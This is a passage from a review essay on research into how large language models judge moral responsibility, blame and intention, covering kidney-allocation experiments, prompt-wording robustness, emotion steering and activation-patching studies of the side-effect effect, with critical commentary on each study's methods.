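The medical experiments address control more directly. In the August 2026 study by Hosseini and colleagues, two patients need the same kidney. The only difference between them is that Patient B smokes, drinks heavily, abuses drugs or eats badly, which can sometimes lead to kidney failure. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran seven of these both with and without reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. The human baseline came from a 2024 study by Lok Chan and colleagues.

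In one set of scenarios, a kidney goes to Patient A rather than Patient B because of Patient B's habit. People and models rated from 1 to 5 how responsible Patient B was for the habit, for the kidney failure and for not getting the transplant.

| Average rating | Habit | Kidney failure | Losing the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.42 | 3.94 | 3.56 |
| Models with reasoning | 4.41 | 3.91 | 3.55 |
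| Models without reasoning | 4.45 | 3.66 | 3.23 |

The patient probably has the most control over the habit. Kidney failure also depends on luck, since many people with the same habit never develop it. Losing the transplant depends on the shortage of kidneys and on someone else's decision. All three groups gave lower ratings as the patient's control decreased, as the control principle would suggest. However, the patient is also a less direct cause at each step, so the ratings may reflect causation as much as control.

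The type of habit made almost no difference to people's or models' ratings. Someone who cared about control might hold a drug user less responsible than a person with a poor diet, because addiction makes it hard to stop. But the scenarios do not mention addiction, so the similar ratings are only weak evidence that models overlook it.

Patient B gave up the habit after the diagnosis in half of the scenarios and continued it in the other half. Stopping lowered the models' ratings of responsibility for losing the transplant by 0.89 and for the disease by 0.46. People's ratings fell by 0.79 and 0.33. Stopping after the diagnosis cannot undo the damage that led to it. Both people and models therefore seem to have let the patient's later good conduct excuse an earlier result, unless they assumed that continuing had made the disease worse.

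Hosseini and colleagues also ran versions about lung cancer and hip replacement, for which they had no human ratings. Smoking does not cause the arthritis that makes a hip replacement necessary, though it makes recovery from the operation riskier. On average, the models rated smokers' responsibility at 3.63 for lung cancer but only 1.75 for the arthritis, so they were not simply holding smokers responsible for any illness.

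### Patients who could not have known

Another set of scenarios varied what Patient B knew about the danger. The patient either knew that smoking could cause kidney failure, did not know but could easily have found out, or had no easy way of finding out and lived among people who did not know either. These scenarios come closer to testing control than anything else in these legal and medical studies, because people cannot take steps to avoid a danger they have no way of knowing about. But they still test knowledge, since even an uninformed patient could have chosen not to smoke.

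The models and people rated how much they agreed with four statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column shows the largest difference in people's average ratings between any two of the three conditions.

| Statement | Models, patient knew | Models, no easy way to know | People, largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the habit | 6.38 | 3.87 | 0.03 |
| Responsible for the kidney failure | 5.07 | 2.08 | 0.41 |
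| At fault for not getting the kidney | 3.82 | 1.45 | 0.61 |
| Unfair to decide on the basis of the habit | 5.30 | 6.21 | 0.14 |

Models almost completely excused patients who had no easy way of knowing, giving them an average fault rating of 1.45, less than half a point above the minimum. People's average rating across all three conditions was 4.84, and their averages for the individual conditions differed by at most 0.61, so they must have rated these patients above 4. On this question, the models followed the control principle much more closely than people did. The models rated patients who knew and patients who could easily have found out similarly, which fits the common view that avoidable ignorance is no excuse.

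The models' ratings of responsibility for the habit fell by 2.5 points, which is harder to defend, because a person who does not know that smoking can damage the kidneys still chooses to smoke. People's ratings hardly changed, which seems right. The models may have rated whether the patient deserved criticism for smoking.

When the patient knew the risk, the models rated responsibility for the habit and the disease close to people's averages of 5.95 and 5.17, but they rated fault about a point lower than people did. Models therefore seem reluctant to find fault with sick people, as well as more willing than people to excuse those who did not know the risk.

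In three further conditions, someone had told the patient that the habit did not cause kidney failure. The models treated these patients much like those with no easy way of knowing. It made little difference whether the false advice came from a person, an AI agent or an unnamed third party. The scenarios do not specify whether the patient had good reason to trust the advice, which would matter for blame, since a smoker who believed a doctor has a better excuse than one who believed a stranger.

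### Who should get the kidney

In the scenarios about knowledge, the models also decided whether the kidney should go to Patient A, Patient B or one of them at random. Patient B had given up the habit, was unlikely to return to it and had the same prospects as Patient A.

People chose Patient A 67.6% of the time and Patient B only 3.2% of the time. The models chose randomly in 82.6% of cases. Models with reasoning chose Patient A 9.4% of the time, and those without it 24.7%. The models also agreed more strongly than people that deciding based on the habit would be unfair, averaging 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9. Hosseini and colleagues call the difference between holding the patient responsible and acting on that judgment a judgment–consequence gap.

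Two models were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout nearly always chose Patient A, which made it harsher than people. GPT-5.4-mini was closest to people overall but gave the kidney to Patient B about 20% of the time.

Models without reasoning were also much less likely to count the habit against Patient B when Patient B had no easy way of knowing the risk. In that case, the share choosing Patient A fell by about two thirds.

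Hosseini and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap. In the seven models they tested both ways, turning reasoning on raised the rating of responsibility for the disease by 0.36 and for losing the transplant by 0.56. It also raised the share of random choices from 81.5% to 88.0%, but most of that increase came from two models. The share of choices for Patient A fell from 32.8% to 1.7% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 58.9% to 46.1% in GPT-5.4-mini. The other five models chose Patient A at most 5% of the time in either mode, so reasoning could not lower that share much.

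The format of the conversation mattered more. In the main experiment, a model answered every question about every scenario in one long conversation. When each question had its own session, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%. Random choice was still the most common answer, but its higher share in the long conversation seems to come partly from models repeating their earlier answers.

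### Principle or training

It is consistent to judge that someone is responsible and refuse to act on that judgement. The control principle limits whom we may blame, but it does not imply that we should withhold treatment from everyone we may blame. Many people think that doctors should treat patients according to need, whatever the patients did. Someone can believe that a drunk driver is to blame for a crash and that the ambulance crew should still treat the driver first if the driver has the worst injuries.

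Hosseini and colleagues argue that the models are applying such a principle and not merely avoiding controversy. The models called it unfair to decide based on the habit. If they were only avoiding the question, they should also have readily chosen the option "decline to choose". When the researchers offered five of the models this option instead of "decide randomly", they chose it 59.1% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the random option. Relabelling the random option as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" made much less difference.

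The researchers also examined written reasoning or explanations from five models. In 97% of the 279 cases where a model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose randomly, the text acknowledged that responsibility and gave fairness as the reason to set it aside. However, a keyword search did most of the sorting, and explanations of a random choice almost always mention fairness. The explanations may not reveal what produced the decision, but they do show that the models had not overlooked the patient's responsibility.

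An earlier study by the same team with John Dickerson casts some doubt on whether models have a general commitment to equal treatment. There, patients differed in attributes such as age, health and number of dependants, and models rarely chose a coin flip. A model committed to treating all patients equally would presumably not favour a patient for having children. The models seem to follow a narrower principle, that doctors should not hold past behaviour against a patient. Medical ethics supports that principle, but training that penalised a model for sounding judgemental about smokers or drug users would also encourage it.

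Training can also produce a principle. If developers reward a model for treating people equally, successful training should produce a model that treats people equally, calls unequal treatment unfair and gives the same answer however the question is worded. Most of the evidence against a superficial habit is therefore just as compatible with thorough training. Hosseini and colleagues did not test models that had only been pretrained, which would be the most direct way to find out whether later training produced the preference. Llama 4 Scout's harshness suggests that turning a model into a chatbot does not always produce it.

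Posner and Saran suggest an explanation for their simulated judges that may also fit the simulated doctors. Textbooks and judicial opinions describe judges as following the law, even though other things often influence real judges, so a model trained on those texts would learn the official account of judging. A model could similarly learn from medical texts to follow the official account of how doctors should treat patients. The negligence experiment is a partial exception, because custom influenced the models more than cost did, contrary to what the law textbooks recommend.

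A new scenario could help separate these explanations. Suppose a driver who was texting hits a pedestrian, and both need the only available unit of blood. A model that does not use blame to allocate care should choose randomly here too. If it has only learned not to penalise people for unhealthy habits, it might give the blood to the pedestrian. Researchers could change the story so that the driver was careful and the brakes failed without warning. If a model favoured the pedestrian equally in both versions, it would be penalising the driver for causing the injury, whether or not the driver could have prevented it.

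## Changing the wording, the mood and the model's internals

A judge who follows the control principle should reach the same verdict on the careful driver regardless of the judge's mood or whether the driver or a bystander tells the story. The verdict should change if the brakes worked and the driver chose not to use them. A model that applies the principle must therefore be sensitive to control and invariant, meaning that its verdict does not change when an irrelevant feature does.

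Researchers need to test both whether a judge's blame responds to control and whether it stays the same when irrelevant features change. A judge who blames nobody would pass only the second test, and one who reacts to every word would pass only the first. Researchers also need to know which features are irrelevant. Philosophers disagree about outcomes, since Moore thinks harm adds to blame and Enoch does not, but no view of moral luck makes a driver's blame depend on the grammar of the story or the judge's mood.

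The experiments below changed many things about a story or a model, but not whether the agent had control, so they mostly test whether judgments stay the same when other details change. The best evidence on whether judgments change with control is still the paired scenarios of Fränken and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 judged conduct less permissible when the harm was avoidable.

### Everyday conflicts, retold

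For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways meant to leave the conflict unchanged. Four other models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everybody or nobody was at fault. They could also decline to give a verdict.

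The researchers also left the text of some posts unchanged and changed only how they asked for the verdict. The last three rows of the table come from 100 such posts.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same prompt repeated) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail altered or added, or one sentence removed | 7.5% |
| A remark added about who was right or how someone usually behaves | 10.8% |
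| Retold in the first person, without the forum's jargon | 21.3% |
| Retold in the third person | 27.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions or categories, only the post | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed verdicts no more than chance variation did. Retelling the story changed them much more, but a retelling can give readers some reason to judge differently. A reader may distrust people who describe their own quarrels, and a third-person version presents the same claims as facts. The study did not ask people to judge the rewritten posts, so it is unclear how much human verdicts would have changed. Moving the instructions is a cleaner test because it adds no information about the conflict. It still changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

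In one post, the narrator had questioned a girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models initially blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced the closing question with a statement that the narrator had done nothing wrong, three models blamed the narrator. Across all posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Saying that other people disapproved raised it by 4.3 points. The second effect is easier to defend, because other people's opinions are some evidence.

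How often the models' verdicts changed after the posts were rewritten varied widely with the original verdict. Verdicts against the other party changed only 8.9% of the time, and verdicts against the narrator 29.8%. Verdicts blaming everybody changed 50.6% of the time and verdicts blaming nobody 54.0%, though elsewhere the paper gives 30.2% for this last group without explaining the difference.

Part of this gap arises because some verdicts were more common than others. The models blamed the other party in 55.6% of the original posts. If a rewrite made a model draw a new verdict at random in the same proportions, it would blame the other party again more than half the time, while a rare verdict would nearly always change. That would make rare verdicts flip at most about 2.3 times as often as verdicts that blamed the other party, but verdicts that blamed nobody flipped six times as often.

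"Nobody is at fault" is also the right verdict on the careful driver, but models might change it less often there because the story plainly rules out fault. In a quarrel between partners, blaming nobody is often a close call, and the models changed their verdicts most on posts where their repeated answers already varied.

When the models weren't told to judge, they often just gave advice, and the share of answers that put the fault on the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. A forced-choice study may therefore find much more blame than the same model would express to someone who simply describes a problem. Another model sorted the free-form answers into categories. Two people who checked a sample agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time, but they agreed 89% of the time on whether the answer blamed the narrator.

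Reasoning did not make verdicts much more stable. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the prompt format changed. Verdicts were less stable when the written reasoning included a check of the conclusion, most likely because hard cases make both checking and changed verdicts more common.

### When a few words change the meaning

A model could pass the test of trivial edits by barely responding to small changes of any kind. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested for this failure in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in 30 short descriptions of behaviour in ways that greatly changed the meaning. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". 374 Americans and four models rated how ethical each act was,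 from −4 to 4.

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original wording, but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new wording. The table shows three of the items, with ratings from people and from a mini version of GPT-4.

| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
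| Campaigned to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Left children in a hot car for two hours → two seconds | −3.35 → −1.87 | −3.90 → −3.65 |

The case of the children left in the car is the closest of these to the negligence cases. Shortening the absence removes nearly all the danger, but GPT-4 mini's answers hardly changed.

On average, ratings moved by 2.20 points for people, 1.25 for CENTAUR, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 0.42 for GPT-4 mini. CENTAUR is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on about 10 million answers from psychology experiments to respond as people do, but the fine-tuning made almost no difference on these items.

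Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar wording and not from similar meaning. That is too strong a claim about all four models, since Llama's and CENTAUR's ratings shifted more than half as far as people's did. Even GPT-4 mini's rating shifted by 2.4 points when traps for stray cats became traps for rats. Some of the new items were also absurd, such as one about an elderly mosquito in a lift, and people's ratings of the new items varied more. But GPT-4 mini also rated an ordinary item, running a marathon on the proper course, at −3.90, slightly worse than taking a shortcut.

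These models are old, and a current one may well detect a single changed letter. The method is still right for testing control, because a few words can decide whether a driver deserves blame, as in "She saw the child too late to stop" and "She saw the child in time to stop." A model that matches people's judgments on the first sentence may have learned what people usually think about drivers who hit children, and only testing it on the second would show this.

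### Telling a model which rule to follow

A model that does not apply a principle on its own may apply it when the prompt states it. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) examined whether a legislature could rely on a model to carry out its moral choices. They gave 41 dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini. Most were about sacrificing a few people to save more. Some prompts contained no moral guidance. Others told the model to save as many lives as possible, to treat human dignity as absolute and never weigh lives against each other, or to balance the two concerns.

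| Instruction | GPT-4 intervened | o3-mini intervened | GPT-3.5 refused to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 75.8% | 24.0% |
| Never weigh lives | 70.2% | 13.4% | 69.1% |
| Balance | 88.9% | 72.6% | 80.2% |
| Save the most lives | 87.1% | 81.8% | 5.4% |

GPT-4 mostly still chose to sacrifice the few when it was told never to weigh lives. The exception was the footbridge case, where the only way to stop a train is to push a large man into its path, and GPT-4 refused every time. But it still diverted a trolley towards one person to save five, and approved a surgeon's plan to cut up a healthy patient for organs, which breaks the rule at least as badly as pushing the man. The surgeon's case may have been confusing, because the researchers had adapted some of the stories by adding a sentence about pulling a lever. Still, a model that was applying the rule would not follow it only in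 the footbridge case.

The reasoning model, o3-mini, applied the absolute rule in all three. Engel and colleagues count its response to the balancing instruction as a failure, since the model intervened about as often as it did with no guidance. But success is hard to define here, because the instruction does not specify how many lives outweigh one person's dignity. A model could follow it and intervene in almost any share of cases.

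The models were choosing what to do rather than whom to blame. If the result carries over to blame, a strict instruction such as "never blame anyone for what they could not have prevented" should be easier for a reasoning model to follow than one that asks it to weigh partial control. Following the strict instruction would show that the model can apply the principle when told to, not that it does so by default.

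### Anger, remorse and outrage

Anger from an unrelated film makes people blame careless strangers more. *Sparks of Rationality* includes a version of that experiment on open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families. The models read about negligent or wrongful acts, such as a salesman hiding a defect in a used car, and rated whether the person should be blamed and whether the punishment should be severe.

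The researchers made the models "angry" either by describing the feeling in the prompt or by steering, which means adding a pattern associated with anger to the model's hidden states while it wrote its answer. Steering tended to raise both blame and recommended punishment when thinking was on. With thinking off, the increase shrank or disappeared in some models and reversed in others. The Olmo3 models often responded weakly or inconsistently to a prompt about anger but strongly to steering.

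One might hope that thinking would have the opposite effect. People who expect to have to justify their judgement are less affected by anger. In *Sparks of Rationality*, anger seems to have affected the verdict through the written reasoning. In some tests with gambles, the researchers steered only the reasoning and left the final answer alone, and the choices shifted in broadly the same way as when they steered both.

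The added pattern may not have been anger in the ordinary sense. Angry people recommend less welfare for the poor, but many of the "angry" models recommended more. The researchers suspect that the pattern also contained something like moral outrage or compassion.

Another experiment attached the emotion to the person in the story. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added a feeling to each of 4,678 first-person descriptions of contested behaviour, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated how acceptable the behaviour was on a 7-point scale. Qwen-3-8B rated it 1.21 points higher on average with a positive emotion and 1.15 lower with a negative one. GPT-5.1's ratings changed by only 0.12 and 0.24.

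They also used sets of claims with an agreed answer. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to buy dinner because it is an anniversary, but unreasonable to expect it because you cheated on him. Adding a negative emotion made Llama-3.1-8B rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of the sets, compared with 3% for GPT-5.1.

A narrator's feelings are sometimes relevant. Remorse raised the models' ratings even though it is a negative emotion, and relief could lower them, perhaps because it suggests that the narrator expected to get into trouble. Human judges draw similar inferences about character. Saim and Jiang report that people did not show the models' general pattern, but they asked only four people. Negative emotions lowered one annotator's average rating by 0.26 and raised another's by 0.85, so the sample is too small to show how people respond in general.

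In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied punishment with a game. One player splits 30 points with another, either equally or by keeping a larger share of up to 20. An observer, who has 10 points, can give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the first player's earnings. The observers were 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and 1,017 simulated agents for each of four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Before deciding, each observer rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt and how strongly.

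People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished more often than people overall. Their punishment jumped when the split went from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high. Cost reduced their punishment less than it reduced people's, though it had more effect on the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, than on the other two. The negative correlation between pleasant feelings and punishment was also much stronger in o3-mini (−0.73) than in people (−0.19).

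### Is this an emotional account of blame?

Liu and colleagues think something like an emotion guides the models' decisions. Their main evidence is that agents punished more when asked to report their feelings. They argue that an association picked up from training text could not by itself explain this.

If a model punishes more after reporting disgust, that does not show that an emotion caused the punishment. A model's next words depend on the words before them, including its own. In human writing, someone who has just said they are disgusted by a selfish act usually goes on to condemn it, so a model that had learned only this pattern would also punish more after reporting disgust. The correlations between reported anger and punishment don't show causation either. The researchers gave each agent the profile of a real participant, including a score for sensitivity to injustice, and a high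 score could raise both the reported anger and the punishment without either causing the other.

Telling a model in the prompt that it is angry has the same weakness. *Sparks of Rationality* describes models that reason calmly from the stated feeling to the choice, much as someone might work out what an angry character would do. Steering is better evidence because it doesn't involve telling the model how it feels. It shows that an internal pattern related to emotional language can make a model's verdict harsher. But the researchers put the pattern there, so the result doesn't show whether a model's ordinary blame depends on such a pattern.

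To support an emotional account, a study would need to show that a story about an injured child produces the pattern without any prompting, and that removing the pattern reduces the blame. None of these three studies tested this. Future work could also ask the steered models whether the agent could have prevented the harm. In Alicke's theory, the wish to blame makes people overestimate an agent's control, so an angry judge should be more likely to say yes. If only the blame rating rose, anger would be making the model harsher without changing its view of the facts.

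For now the evidence supports only the claim that emotional language and the internal patterns related to it can shift models' moral ratings. When the emotion has nothing to do with the case, such a shift is a failure of invariance, whether or not the model feels anything.

### Good and bad side effects

The most detailed work on a model's internals concerns the side-effect effect, also called the Knobe effect after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In his story, a company chairman's decision harms the environment in one version and helps it in the other. Most people call the harm intentional but not the help, although the chairman's attitude is the same in both versions. A bad result seems to change what people believe about his mind.

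This matters for blame because, in Malle's path model, people judge intention first. If a bad result can make an act seem more intentional, it might also make an accident seem more preventable.

Early chat models were hard to study this way because their answers barely varied. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), GPT-3.5 gave the chairman "a lot of blame" for the harm in every run and "a lot of praise" for the help in 516 of 520 runs. Both answers were at the top of the scale, so the test could not show a difference between blame and praise.

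Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used 80 stories with the same structure, half with harmful side effects and half with beneficial ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Models rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused the deaths. The effect is the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for beneficial ones:

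Δ = μ(harmful) − μ(beneficial)

| Model | Pretrained only | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

For comparison, 22 people who rated 20 of the stories in an earlier study showed an effect of 3.15. In a larger, 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, fine-tuning raised the effect from 0.39 to 6.07.

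Fine-tuning matters, as it did for the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues measured, but it may not have created the asymmetry. A model that has only learned to continue text is often bad at answering a question with a number, and Llama's pretrained averages of 5.59 and 5.35 are close to the middle of the scale. The pretrained model could have learned the human pattern but been unable to express it. Raimondi and colleagues think fine-tuning amplified an asymmetry that was already latent in the model.

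### How patching works

The last column of the table comes from activation patching, which means copying part of one model's internal state into another while it processes a text. A language model passes its hidden state through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. The pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model have the same layers in the same order, so a state from one fits into the other. The procedure has five steps:

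1. Run a story through the pretrained model and save its hidden state after a chosen layer, say layer 11.
2. Put that state into the fine-tuned model at the same point.
3. Let the fine-tuned model's remaining layers, from 12 onwards, finish the calculation and produce a rating.
4. Do this for all 80 stories and calculate Δ.
5. Repeat the whole process for every other layer.

Replacing the state at the best layer in each model almost eliminated the side-effect effect. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores the bias in a small set of middle and later layers, and that replacing the state at one critical layer removes it.

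Their procedure does not establish where the bias is located. The state after layer 11 contains the results of all the layers up to that point, so patching in the pretrained state replaces the results of eleven fine-tuned layers, not just one. Patching after the final layer would replace almost everything the fine-tuned model had computed, so the effect would drop to roughly the pretrained level wherever the bias had been. A low Δ at layer 11 does show that the later fine-tuned layers do not produce the effect when they start from the pretrained model's state. Patching the fine-tuned model's state into the pretrained model would test whether the early layers are enough to produce it.

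The zeros also need explaining, because the patched Llama went below both of the models it came from; even the pretrained one had an effect of 0.24. A model that answered 5 to every story would also score exactly zero. The researchers checked for general damage with four standard benchmarks. The patched models scored only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points lower on average than the fine-tuned ones, though Mistral lost almost ten points on a test of truthfulness. None of the benchmarks includes questions about intentions. It would be better to test whether the patched model still distinguishes killing on purpose from killing by accident.

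### From intention to control

In every story, the agent knows what will happen and could decide against it. Bill, for example, can keep his gadget off the market. Because the agent always has control, the experiment cannot show where a model represents control or whether the patch would affect it.

The method would transfer easily, however. A researcher could patch a model while it judges three drivers: one whose brakes fail in an empty street, one whose brakes fail and who hits a child, and one who hits a child despite having working brakes. A patch that removed only the influence of bad outcomes would make the first two blame ratings similar and leave the third high. If all three ratings became similar, the patch would have removed the model's ability to assign blame, and a researcher who measured only the outcome effect would mistake that for a success.

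Control may be harder to find than intention. When Yu and colleagues steered models' hidden states, the verdicts responded less reliably to steering for control than for intention.
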